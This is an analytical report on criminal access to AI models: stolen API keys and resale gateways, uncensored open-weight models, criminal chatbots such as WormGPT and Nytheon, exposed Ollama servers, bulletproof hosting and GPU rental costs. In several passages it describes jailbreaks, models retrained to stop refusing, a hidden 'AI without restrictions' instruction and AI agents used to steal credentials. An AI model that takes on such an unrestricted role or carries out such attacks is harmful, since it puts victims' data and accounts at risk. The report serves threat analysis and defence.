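The average price of AI accounts on the underground forums Google watches more than doubled during the year, according to a Google report published in September 2026 and described in ITmedia's Japanese article *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*. The numbers of buyers and sellers both grew sharply, with demand concentrated on Claude, Gemini and automated programming tools. The most likely explanation for the price increase is that demand grew faster than supply, but the average could also have risen because more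 valuable accounts, such as company ones, made up a larger share of those on offer. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, told journalists that forum users pay little for private accounts and much more for company ones, according to Infor.pl.

Even after doubling, these prices are tiny compared with the cost of hardware for a frontier-scale model. A forum novice can use a strong model for a month for $60, with some outages. A gang with a stolen trillion-parameter model would need half a GPU node to run it at all, and would be competing with sellers who pay nothing for computing.

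### What attackers did with hosted models

Anthropic's report gives the most detail on what criminals can do with this access. It describes several people whom the company suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it. They stole AI keys from companies they broke into and used the keys to run further attacks. One key worked for about three weeks, during which the attacker broke into a French retail chain and tested another company's defences.

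The attackers used AI models to carry out much of these attacks. In one, the intruder went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud account in about three hours. In another, an affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Nearly all of this was done by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports a similar case described by Google, in which a suspected criminal used an AI coding chatbot with a set of written instructions to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours.

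Stolen keys also made a large campaign possible for one person with few resources. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks for a month, accessing the models only through stolen keys. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist got inside at least 14 of them. The stolen data went into a website where people linked to a political movement could be looked up by name. The activist was not motivated by money, so the case is weak evidence of whether such attacks would be profitable.

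A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 had broken into hotel booking and financial platforms, and in one case tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data. The criminal then tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over its keys for several providers' models, and switched to using them. Over roughly four days, the criminal attacked about 30 AI companies to get access to a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed, and Anthropic says the criminal never got into its own systems. The case shows that at least one criminal wanted a frontier model badly enough to attack dozens of companies for it. But the criminal tried to get access through other companies, so Anthropic would still have run the model and the criminal would not have needed its weights.

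Anthropic warns that these cases are not typical, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. It judges that AI let single operators do what would previously have taken a team. That is plausible for the activist, whose output was very large for one person. It is harder to judge for the ShinyHunters affiliates, because the collective was known for large thefts and the attacks used familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. Humans still chose the targets and handled the money. Anthropic sells the models it describes and wants to show that it catches abuse, so its claims about the power of AI and about having disrupted every case deserve some caution.

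The cases involve Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models, though it could have missed some, and says that safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to do harmful hacking tasks. If those safeguards work, criminals have so far achieved these results without Anthropic's strongest models, and a stolen copy of one might let them do more.

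In other cases it is unclear whether criminals used a hosted model. Google reported in May that criminals planning a mass attack had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular server management tool. Google believes they did not use Gemini and has not named the model, so they might have used another company's service or run a model on their own machine.

Anthropic notes that a stolen key gives an attacker cover, because the provider's records point to the key's owner. But the provider can still see the requests, and Anthropic was able to reconstruct the attackers' tools, targets and working methods in detail and ban their accounts. Criminals running stolen weights would avoid this risk of detection, which grows as providers get better at spotting misuse. So far, though, attackers have often got what they wanted before anyone stopped them.

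### Running a gateway and running a model

Like a company that serves AI models, a mixer has paying customers, measures their usage and has to stay online. But its gateway only forwards text between customers and the model provider. An ordinary server can do this for many customers at once. The provider stores the weights, allocates memory for each conversation's KV cache, batches requests and replaces broken GPUs.

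Jet Night's operators used stolen keys, so they didn't need their own GPUs to run the models. Their traffic gives an idea of how many they would otherwise have needed. Half a million calls in eight hours is about 17 a second. If each answer was only 500 tokens long, the models had to write about 8,700 tokens a second. In the test described earlier, 16 H200s running Kimi K3 produced about 147 tokens a second in total. At that rate, the operators would have needed 59 copies of the model, or 944 GPUs. Newer chips and better software might cut this tenfold, and the closed models involved may be smaller than Kimi K3, but the number would still be large for a criminal business.

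Criminals also don't need to write their own gateway software. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group lists freely available programs that combine many accounts behind one address, open new accounts automatically and track each account's remaining usage. Hackers linked to the Chinese state use some of the same tools. A working gateway therefore shows that its operators can install and maintain web software. Building a custom relay, as some criminals do, takes more skill.

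Criminals in this trade can also automate work at scale. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. Anthropic also found that this person had exposed one machine's address and several of the credentials that controlled the operation. Machines searching apps can keep working when one of them fails, whereas a fault in one of the GPUs sharing a large model can stop them all.

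Reselling stolen access also gives a group no practice at diagnosing faults in a model it runs itself. If a victim cancels a key, the reseller restores service by adding another. When a model spread over many GPUs slows down or produces nonsense, its operator has to work out whether the cause is a chip, the network, the inference engine or the way the weights were loaded.

The sales side would carry over, so anyone who got a stolen frontier-scale model running would find subscribers, payment channels and a working gateway already in place. Many people who run their own models use software that accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, and the attackers Pillar described looked for open servers that included many running such software. A mixer could therefore add a stolen model to its gateway as one more source, and its customers might notice only that outages were rarer.

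Some LLMjackers run models themselves. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of running open-weight models inside clouds it had broken into. In the September case that ITmedia describes, an intruder started powerful GPU machines at a victim's expense. According to Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking*, Google also found attackers searching for exposed servers where they could install their own models. Running a model takes more skill than reselling keys, but a server that already runs one has the right software, and an open-weight model small enough to fit on it usually comes with instructions.

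## Small open models that criminals run themselves

Criminals can get a private model without stealing one. Thousands of open-weight models are free to download, and a free program called Ollama runs them on the user's own computer, where no company can see the requests or cut off access. Models that fit on a home computer are much smaller than those a thief would want, since even a good gaming card holds only about 40 billion parameters.

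### Uncensored models on home computers

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse criminal requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reports that researchers have published ways of doing this. Hobbyists share the retrained models as "uncensored" models, often for writing fiction, so a novice can download one without training anything.

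Some forum users now prefer these models to the stronger ones that companies host. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a 2026 review by the security company ReliaQuest, describes a shift towards open models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. A jailbreak for Claude or ChatGPT can stop working whenever the company tightens its filters, while a downloaded model stays the same and keeps its user's requests private. ReliaQuest finds that many users accept weaker answers in return.

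The answers can be much weaker. BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, tested the most popular uncensored models and got no ready-to-use attack tool from any of them, according to CNews' *Теневой ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report. The best scripts had a sensible structure, but their main parts failed or only partly worked, and the worst would not start. Oleg Skulkin, who heads the company's threat intelligence, thinks such models help experienced attackers with routine programming but don't make up for a novice's lack of skill. CNews doesn't name the models, so it is unclear how much of the weakness came from their size.

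Talos also notes that larger models generally give better answers but need more powerful hardware. In a study published in December 2026, the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University put open-weight models 5 to 13 months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. That estimate presumably describes the best open models, such as Kimi K3, so someone limited to what a gaming card can run is further behind. The gap may also be wider than it looks, because the best systems now solve more than 90% of the tasks in two popular tests, which leaves little room to show a difference.

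### What is inside the criminal chatbots

Many novices subscribe to a criminal chatbot instead of running even a small model themselves. Sellers often claim to have built these chatbots specially for crime.

WormGPT, the best-known name, appeared on an underground forum in June 2023, and one of its creators shut it down that August, according to the security company Cato Networks (2025). Kaspersky, another security company, found that many websites and advertisements offering WormGPT were scams, and that its creators had warned buyers about fakes before the closure, according to CNews' *Специалисты Kaspersky Digital Footprint Intelligence обнаружили в даркнете почти 3000 сообщений* (2024).

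Hughes and colleagues reproduce a 2024 forum post by people who said they had developed a much-publicised criminal chatbot, which the researchers leave unnamed. The developers said it used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better. They were complaining about press coverage, so they had a reason to play the product down, but other forum members had already reached the same view.

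Later sellers reused the WormGPT name for products that share no code with the original, according to Rapid7. Cato found versions that ran on xAI's closed model Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. The seller of the Mixtral version might have run the model or paid a hosting company to run it.

One version, WormGPT 4, cost $50 a month, or $220 for lifetime access that included the source code, according to the Russian magazine Хакер (2025). Its developers would not say which model it used. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, classes WormGPT 4 as a purpose-built malicious model, while Rapid7 calls the newer versions marketing shells. The price supports Rapid7's view, since anyone who had trained a valuable model would be unlikely to sell lifetime access and the source code for $220. When Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for ransomware that would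 lock PDF files, it produced a working script with strong encryption and a ransom note, though the researchers said a person would still have to adapt the code to get past ordinary defences.

The best evidence about any of these services comes from leaked source code. Positive Technologies and ITMO obtained the code of a service that Ведомости's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* identifies as WormGPT, and found that it used Mistral-7B, an open-weight model of about 7 billion parameters. The model drew its answers from publicly available articles on cybersecurity. A hidden instruction told it to act as an AI without restrictions, according to CNews's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026). The advertisements promised automatic port scanning (probing a computer for ways in) and viruses that rewrite themselves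 to escape detection, but the service had neither feature.

More than 4,000 people had registered with the service, and about 200 had paid. One gaming card could probably have served them all. Mistral-7B takes up 3.5 GB at 4 bits, so a card that reads 1 TB a second from its memory could generate at most about 285 tokens a second for one user, and more in total when serving several users at once. Because the researchers saw the code, this is stronger evidence than an advertisement or a conversation with the product. But it covers only one service, and so many sellers use the WormGPT name that it shows little about the others.

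Nytheon AI is the most elaborate of the services that researchers have analyzed. Its operators advertised it on Telegram and on XSS, a Russian-language hacking forum. Cato Networks (2025) found that the operators had collected several public models, converted them to a file format for home computers, and loaded them into Ollama. The table lists the five main models, with descriptions from Cato and from SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*. The last column assumes 4 bits per weight and excludes the memory needed for conversations.

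| Nytheon's name | Original model | Purpose | Parameters | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nytheon Coder | Meta's Llama 3.2 | General text | 18.4 billion | 9.2 GB |
| Nytheon GMA | Google's Gemma 3 | Summaries and translation | 4.3 billion | 2.2 GB |
| Nytheon Vision | Meta's Llama 3.2-Vision | Reading images | 9.8 billion | 4.9 GB |
| Nytheon R1 | Reka AI's Reka Flash 3 | Step-by-step reasoning | 20.9 billion | 10.5 GB |
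| Nytheon Coder R1 | Alibaba's Qwen2 | Programming | 1.8 billion | 0.9 GB |

The five models together need about 28 GB, so two good gaming cards could hold them. The operators also used services from OpenAI and Microsoft to turn speech into text, and from Mistral AI to read text in images. They updated the platform often and fixed faults, so they had some skill at keeping several models running. However, each model fits on a single card, so they would not have needed to split one across several cards.

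Other chatbots turned out to offer less than Nytheon. Google found that Xanthorox was a front for jailbroken commercial models. GhostGPT, sold on Telegram, probably uses a jailbroken ChatGPT or an open model, but outsiders have confirmed little about it. When Talos tried to buy FraudGPT, the seller supplied a username and password that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency for a program to break through FraudGPT's own login page. Several other buyers reported similar experiences. Rapid7 reports that services using the FraudGPT name now mostly pass requests to jailbroken commercial models.

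The number of sellers who run a model themselves is hard to estimate. BI.ZONE estimates that about 70% of the uncensored products discussed on the forums it watches are reworked open-source models, and that the other 30% are public models with a ready-made jailbreak. But sellers of reworked models don't necessarily own GPUs, because many legitimate companies host open-weight models and charge per request.

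### How many people pay for them

The known customer numbers are small. Vedomosti reports that Group-IB, a security company, counted at least three sellers in January 2026, who charged $30 to $200 a month and had more than 1,000 users. If 1,000 people paid, the sellers would have taken in $30,000 to $200,000 a month. If only one user in twenty paid, as in the leaked service, they would have taken in $1,500 to $10,000. WormGPT 4 had 571 subscribers on its Telegram channel, not all of whom were necessarily customers. KawaiiGPT, a free chatbot that appeared in July 2025, had just over 500 registered users, by its developers' count.

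Skulkin told Vedomosti that most customers are beginners, who pay because the service saves them from jailbreaking a hosted model or running one on their own hardware. Other specialists the newspaper interviewed think many buyers don't know that similar models are free, and that sellers exploit this. Buyers who want a refund are also unlikely to go to the police, because they bought a hacking tool. Ignorance explains only some of the demand, since a person with an old laptop might sensibly pay $20 a month to use a model that the laptop can't run.

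These businesses could afford gaming cards. They have had little reason to try a larger model, since customers were already paying for one with 7 billion parameters.

### What forum users think of offline models

The study by Hughes and colleagues at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre gives the broadest picture of what criminals themselves think. It uses the centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. The researchers searched for words such as "LLM", "GPT" and "Claude" and found 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. They kept the 97,895 that began in or after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

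There were too many threads to read, so the researchers sampled them in three ways. They picked 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 with the help of a topic model, a program that groups texts on similar subjects. The other 2,603 came from the four-day sort by gpt-oss-20b, which picked out threads about "vibe coding", or making software by describing it to a chatbot. Two researchers analysed all 3,203 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

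The third sample also tests a model that a criminal could run at home. About 80% of the threads that gpt-oss-20b selected were relevant, but it was almost always wrong when it had to choose between narrower categories, such as whether a user had changed working habits or got past an obstacle. A ransomware crew might therefore use a model of this size to separate promising stolen documents from junk, but couldn't rely on it for finer judgements. The researchers used one prompt and did no retraining, so someone who tried harder could probably get better results.

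Forum users talked a lot about criminal chatbots, but mostly to ask for free access or to guess at the future of hacking. People who had tried the tools often said the code didn't work unless an expert guided the model. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of novices learning from these tools or building working programs with them. Interest declined from early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaking the big companies' models instead. But by late 2024, jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually worked for no more than a week.

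Some then began sharing jailbreaks for offline open models, which keep working because nobody can update a model on another person's computer. But Hughes and colleagues report that offline models are generally far less capable and useful than hosted ones, run more slowly, need considerable computing resources, and don't improve. They base this on forum discussions and did not test the models side by side. Users may have been judging models too large or too small for their machines, and small open models have improved since many of the posts. Even so, people who wanted an offline model to work found it a poor substitute, which agrees with BI.ZONE's tests.

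The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and analysed a new sample of 575. The forums' favourite tool in 2026 was Claude, which members could not run on their own computers. From January onwards, they adopted it in large numbers for ordinary programming, at about the same time as legitimate programmers did. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, and more sellers offered fake access to Claude.

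The study covers forums that anybody can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and organised crime. The researchers argue that if AI tools had given criminals a real advantage, the forums would have filled with guides and add-on services, as happened with earlier tools. This is persuasive for anything that criminals would want to sell or need help with, but less so for private use of a small model, because someone who has downloaded one and is content with it needs nothing from a forum.

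### Flashpoint's claim about private machines

Flashpoint's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cybersecurity Threats*, which covers the first half of 2026, makes nearly the opposite claim. Flashpoint, which sells intelligence about criminal forums and chat channels, says that criminals have moved past asking one another for help and now run customised or jailbroken models on private machines, where they produce malicious code and phishing messages out of sight. It bases this on more than 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes.

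That number is far larger than anything in the Cambridge study, but the two sources count different things. Flashpoint counts posts, including advertisements, which it says sellers often repeat on channels such as Telegram. Hughes and colleagues count threads, which often contain many posts. Flashpoint also watches closed channels that the Cambridge data largely miss, so it might well see professional criminals who never visit an open forum.

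Flashpoint could not easily observe the activity it describes, though, because a model on a private machine leaves no trace in a chat channel unless its owner talks about it. Flashpoint gives no example of a model, machine or group. Criminals would ask fewer questions in public if they had learned to run models at home, but they would also ask fewer if they had lost interest in criminal chatbots and gone back to Claude, as the Cambridge data suggest. Flashpoint has a commercial interest in the first explanation, which implies that readers need its kind of access to see what criminals are doing.

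Independent sources support part of the claim. ReliaQuest also saw users recommend models that run locally. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, describes an April 2026 forum post about a free tool that uses a model on the user's own computer to look for weaknesses in a network. The post shows interest in local models, but Sophos stresses that it hasn't checked what the sellers and posters on these forums claim.

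ReliaQuest found that most criminals would rather exploit existing models than build their own, because building good tools is expensive and the results are unreliable. On one Russian-language forum, a user asked why nobody had made a highly capable hacking AI, and others replied that few criminals could afford it. Flashpoint's description of criminals building "bespoke" models is therefore the weakest part of the evidence. BI.ZONE did find developers looking for specialists to train a model further on malware code, but that takes much less work than building one.

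Many individuals probably run small models at home, but nobody knows how many. Flashpoint's evidence doesn't show that anyone runs frontier-scale models, since "private infrastructure" can mean one computer with a gaming graphics card.

### Images, faces and voices

Consumer hardware is most useful to criminals for making fake pictures, voices and video. People often adapt image models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers. A user can do this on a home computer to teach a model a particular face or style. Hughes and colleagues describe large communities of hobbyists who trade these additions, and cite research showing that people who make child sexual abuse images retrain models the same way, partly to get around built-in restrictions.

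Some forum users sell what they make with these models. In 2023 one advertised fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Another described a business that sold sexual content using an invented face and had started with an ordinary PC and paid software. This seller claimed to answer customers with a cloned voice and, occasionally, to appear on live video calls with a false face. Nobody has verified the claim, but the work it describes doesn't require a data centre.

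ReliaQuest found that the most practical discussions it reviewed were about deepfakes, identity fraud and ways around online identity checks. One seller asked $800 for face-swapping software that he said could fool AI detectors, and others wanted to hire people to build automated call centres. But on the forums Hughes and colleagues studied, talk of using deepfakes to defraud companies was mostly speculation based on news reports. They suspect professional fraudsters do this work away from open forums.

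The scam networks that Europol describes have less reason to use a stolen frontier model because fraudsters can already make a convincing face for a video call on consumer hardware. A trillion-parameter language model would not improve the face. It might write better messages, but some fraudsters already get those from jailbroken public chatbots.

### Exposed Ollama servers

Criminals without a gaming card can also use somebody else's, through the same kind of open endpoint that resellers look for. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but owners sometimes open it to the internet for remote access and leave it unprotected. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,000 of these servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

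Far fewer than 175,000 servers were available at any one time. The scans produced 7.23 million observations over nearly ten months, or about 41 per server. Most of these came from 23,000 servers, so the remaining 152,000 averaged fewer than 24 each. Many of those presumably belonged to people who switched their computers off or noticed the mistake.

A little over 30% of the servers were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026), and they sat on home connections as well as in commercial clouds. How people use Ollama gives a fair idea of the size of the models on the servers, though the number of servers is a poor guide. Ollama users mostly want a model that fits the computer they have. On a home machine, that means a few billion parameters, or a few tens of billions with a good graphics card. Nytheon's operators, who ran a business on Ollama, used no model larger than 20.9 billion parameters.

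Some of the cloud servers may be much bigger, and an average would not show a handful of very large ones. If, for illustration, one in a thousand of the 175,000 were a full GPU node, 175 machines could hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. Companies that pay for such machines have more reason to protect them, but a criminal would need only one.

Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a researcher set up a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, to imitate a powerful AI server. It appeared to run an uncensored 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but it only returned the best match from 500 saved answers. A public scanning service listed it within three hours, and an hour later strangers began checking which models it had. Over a month it received more than 113,000 requests, 23% of them aimed at finding or exploiting AI systems.

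In the last week, visitors sent 175 requests to put the model to work. One wanted it to extract information from the documentation for a microprocessor, another to write an erotic novel, and a third to organise social media posts about newly discovered security flaws. Somebody also tried to reach Anthropic's models through the server, hoping it held a paid account. A small model can do most of these jobs, so the intruders may have been trying to avoid paying for a subscription. The experiment can't show what they would have done with a real server that held a much larger model.

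Nearly half of the servers that SentinelLABS and Censys found were set up to let the model use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. An intruder could use one of these servers to get further into its owner's network, which may be more useful to the intruder than the model's answers. The servers are much less useful as a substitute for a GPU node, because a model split between them would have the same internet delays as one split across a botnet. A criminal who controlled thousands of them could still send each one a separate small job.

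## Where criminals could get enough GPUs, and at what price

A criminal group needs at least half of one recent GPU node to run a model of about a trillion parameters. A closed model of 5 trillion parameters, if any is that large, would need 36 H200s at 8 bits, or in practice five eight-GPU nodes. The group could rent GPUs from a host that caters to criminals or from an ordinary cloud company, use machines it has hacked, or buy its own. The richest groups could afford any of these options, but there is no public evidence of criminals running a frontier-scale model on hardware from any of these sources.

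### Bulletproof hosting

Criminals rent servers from bulletproof hosts because these hosts promise not to cooperate with victims or police. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from nine security agencies in six countries led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes how hosts keep that promise. Some demand so much paperwork from anyone requesting a takedown that the request stalls. Others answer complaints from temporary email addresses, or move customers to new internet addresses when defenders block the old ones. In two to five working days, a host can register a new network number, which identifies its block of addresses to the rest of the internet.

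Some hosts own their servers. According to CISA, hosts increasingly resell machines they have leased or stolen from legitimate data centres and cloud companies, which may not know how the machines are being used.

Governments sanctioned two well-known Russian hosting companies in 2025. The US sanctioned Aeza Group, based in St Petersburg, on 1 July. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, its customers included the BianLian ransomware group, the operators of several password-stealing programs, and BlackSprut, a Russian drug marketplace. On 19 November the US, the UK and Australia sanctioned Media Land, whose director, Alexander Volosovik, trades as Yalishanda. According to the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, he had served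 criminals for almost a decade, and his customers included LockBit, Evil Corp and Black Basta.

Sanctions stop law-abiding companies from dealing with a host, but they don't switch off its servers. In CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers*, Zach Edwards of the security company Silent Push says that Media Land would stay online until the networks connecting it to the internet cut it off. By then Aeza had rebuilt its business under new companies and a new director, and governments sanctioned some of those too. Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge* reports that someone complained on a criminal forum about Yalishanda's hosting service in late April 2026, which suggests he was still trading five months after the sanctions.

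Police do more damage when they seize the machines. In October 2026 Dutch police took dozens of Virtualine's servers from a data centre in Limburg. Virtualine, a hosting company, had advertised on crime forums for "all illegal/black hat activities" (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). The raid also shut down hundreds of virtual servers and gave police data on more than 3,000 customers (Cybernews, *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*). Since March, Virtualine had offered a protection plan that gave customers who drew complaints a new shell company and a reactivated server (TechRadar, *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service*), but this was no help once police had the hardware.

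Officials do not describe any of these bulletproof hosts as renting out GPUs. The National Crime Agency says that such hosts offer virtual and dedicated servers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre has published a mock-up of a typical underground advertisement, listing proxy networks, domain registration, and servers for controlling malware and botnets. TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting providers renting cheap infrastructure* summarises research by Sophos, which found tens of thousands of nearly identical servers, most built from a few Windows templates, and linked them to LockBit, Qilin and other groups. At least one host invites customers on its sales page to request a quote that includes a GPU, but a server with one graphics card is far less powerful than one with eight data-centre GPUs joined by fast links.

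This does not prove that nobody offers GPU nodes to criminals, since officials list the services that harm victims, and a host with a few nodes could sell them privately. The economics of hosting are a better reason for doubt. A phishing page, or a server that sends commands to malware, needs little computing power, so a host can divide one cheap machine among many customers, as Virtualine did. Someone running a trillion-parameter model would need most or all of a node. A node with eight H200s costs several hundred thousand dollars, and the host would lose it in a raid.

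The ordinary servers these hosts rent out could hold a small model. A server without a GPU that reads 100 GB a second from memory could generate at most about 28 tokens a second with Mistral-7B at 4 bits, or about five with a 40-billion-parameter model at the same precision. That might be enough for a criminal chatbot with a handful of users at a time.

A host could also lease a GPU node from a legitimate company and sublet it to a criminal group at a higher price. The group would then have a middleman between itself and the company, but would lose the node as soon as the company discovered the arrangement. New internet addresses would not help, because the group would need another node. If police seized the node, they would probably find the stolen weights on it.

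### Rented cloud GPUs

Legitimate cloud companies have far more GPUs than any criminal host, and they rent them by the hour. Opening an account usually takes an email address, a phone number and a payment card. These checks stop few professional criminals, who can rent phone numbers from businesses like the Latvian SIM-box operation.

Quotas, which limit how much of each kind of hardware an account may use, are a bigger obstacle. Large cloud companies typically give new accounts little or no allowance for their best GPUs, so a customer who wants eight H200s has to request more and may have to explain the project to a salesperson. Cloud companies use quotas mainly to ration scarce hardware and prevent unexpectedly large bills, but the request also brings an unknown customer to their attention. Smaller providers often have simpler procedures but fewer machines to rent.

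Scarcity makes it harder for buyers without a track record to get GPUs. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of booking GPU servers in advance by about 15%, which suggests heavy demand. Later that year, Kaspersky noted that AI chips for companies' own machines were still in short supply. During shortages, cloud companies tend to favour customers who sign long contracts, which a gang has good reasons to avoid.

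The US has tried to make its cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring this, and the department proposed one in January 2024. The proposed rule would also have made the companies report any foreigner who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025, and President Trump had by then revoked the 2023 order that the reporting requirement was based on. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use advanced chips over the internet, but its sponsors were mainly concerned with China.

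Even a final rule would have only partly addressed this threat. The reporting requirement covered training, which a group with stolen weights does not need to do. The identity checks covered foreign customers, so they would have missed a front company registered in the US. CISA recommends but does not require broader checks, in which internet providers collect proof of identity, bank details and company records from new customers and verify their contact details. These checks are mainly meant to stop bulletproof hosts from leasing servers to resell, but they would also hinder a gang that rented GPUs directly.

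A criminal group's use of rented GPUs might not look unusual, because running a language model is one of the most common reasons to rent a GPU node. Cloud companies don't normally inspect what customers hold in memory, but they can see payment details, customers' IP addresses and how busy the machines are. A company would be more likely to close the account over a disputed card payment, a police request or a complaint about an attack launched from it than because it had noticed the stolen model. A developer that discovered the theft of its weights could also ask cloud companies to look for the model.

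### What the rent comes to

A month's rent is the number of GPUs times the hourly price per GPU times 730, the average number of hours in a month. At an illustrative $3 an hour, eight GPUs cost $17,520 a month and 40 cost $87,600. Real prices vary widely. In 2025 smaller cloud companies often charged about $2 an hour for the H100, the H200's predecessor. In January 2026 Amazon raised its price for eight H200s to $41.61 an hour in most regions, or about $5.20 per GPU. The table leaves out storage, data transfer and staff.

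| GPUs | What they could run | Monthly rent at $2 an hour | At $3 | At $5.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | $11,680 | $17,520 | $30,368 |
| 16 | Kimi K3, slowly, for a few dozen users | $23,360 | $35,040 | $60,736 |
| 40 | An assumed 5-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits | $58,400 | $87,600 | $151,840 |
| 224 | Kimi K3 for 200 users at once, at the speed of the H200 test | $327,040 | $490,560 | $850,304 |

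A group that needs a model only occasionally could rent GPUs for a few days. Eight H200s cost about $1,000 a day at Amazon's price. Hughes and his colleagues took four days to sort their forum threads, and renting the GPUs for that long to sort stolen files would cost about $4,000, a small fraction of a modest ransom.

Subscription sellers need the GPUs all month. The leaked service that Vedomosti identified as WormGPT had about 200 paying customers. If each paid $60 a month, Jet Night's price, the service would take in $12,000 a month, less than the rent for eight GPUs at $3 an hour each. At Amazon's price, the seller would need about 500 subscribers to pay for eight GPUs and about 2,500 to pay for 40.

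Ransomware groups earn far more, although all estimates of their income are rough. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put ransomware payments at about $820 million in 2025. An equal split among the 120 or so ransomware brands that Europol counted that year would give each about $6.8 million. Most of a ransom usually goes to the affiliate who carried out the attack, and US prosecutors say that LockBit's core team kept 20%. If other groups split ransoms the same way, an average core team would receive about $1.4 million a year. Renting eight H200s for a year at Amazon's price would take about a quarter of that, and renting forty would cost $1.8 million, more than the team's income.

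Ransomware income is very uneven, however. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged the man they believe ran LockBit, alleging that the group had extorted at least $500 million since 2019 and that he had received at least $100 million of it. His alleged share averages more than $20 million a year, and 40 GPUs would have cost less than a tenth of that. Since a few groups like LockBit collect much of the money, most brands must earn less than the average. Chainalysis counts only the payments it can identify, so the true total is probably higher.

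A ransom paid in cryptocurrency is also harder to spend than ordinary income. Large cloud companies expect a card or bank transfer from a named customer, so a gang would first have to pay someone to launder the money. Virtualine took bitcoin from its customers, but there is no sign that it had GPU nodes to rent.

### Hijacked servers

A group that breaks into someone else's cloud account pays no rent and faces no identity checks, because the owner has already passed them. Trend Micro's *Commodified Cybercrime Infrastructure* describes how criminals sort hijacked servers by features such as bandwidth and GPU type to decide how to make money from each one. Google's researchers now count starting GPU machines in victims' accounts among the aims of LLMjacking, according to Help Net Security.

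The clearest published case comes from Google's September 2026 report. In April an intruder got into a company's Google Cloud account using an access token a developer had accidentally exposed. According to ITmedia, the intruder set up AI software there, opened it to the internet, and ran a system that retrieved passages from the company's data for a model to use. The intruder also applied for a larger quota of Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs and kept several machines with 48 virtual processors running at the company's expense.

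These machines were probably too small for a frontier-scale model. Google rents out a machine with 48 virtual processors and one RTX 6000 GPU, which has 96 GB of memory. If the intruder used machines of this kind, each could have held a 128-billion-parameter model, the size of Mistral Medium 3.5, at 4 bits per parameter. Mistral Large 4 takes about 600 GB in practice at 4 bits, so it would need seven of these GPUs, which can't be linked by NVLink.

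It is unclear whether Google granted the extra quota. *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* (Lojo, 2026) mentions only the request, while SiliconANGLE reports that the intruder did start high-performance GPU machines. It is also unclear what the GPUs were for. The intruder installed a gateway program and an AI agent and turned on Google's Gemini service, all of which can work with models on other companies' servers. The case is good evidence that intruders want GPUs, but it doesn't show that this intruder ran a large model on them.

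The Financial Times reported in September that criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models on them, according to LB.ua. The article's example is a Chinese espionage group, presumably UNC6508, which Google suspects of doing this with an open-weight model. Some of the group's earlier break-ins at North American research organisations went unnoticed for more than a year (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). A criminal gang may not have the patience or skill to stay hidden that long. Google has not published the model's size, and it could be small enough to run on one GPU.

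The ShadowRay 2.0 campaign is better evidence of what criminals do when they control GPUs. Ray is free software that spreads AI work over many machines, and its developer intends it for private networks. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that attackers were taking over Ray clusters left open to the internet, some of them with Nvidia GPUs. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the clusters, stole data and passwords, flooded other websites with traffic, and used each cluster to find more. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but this total includes servers that were not hijacked, and many were probably small.

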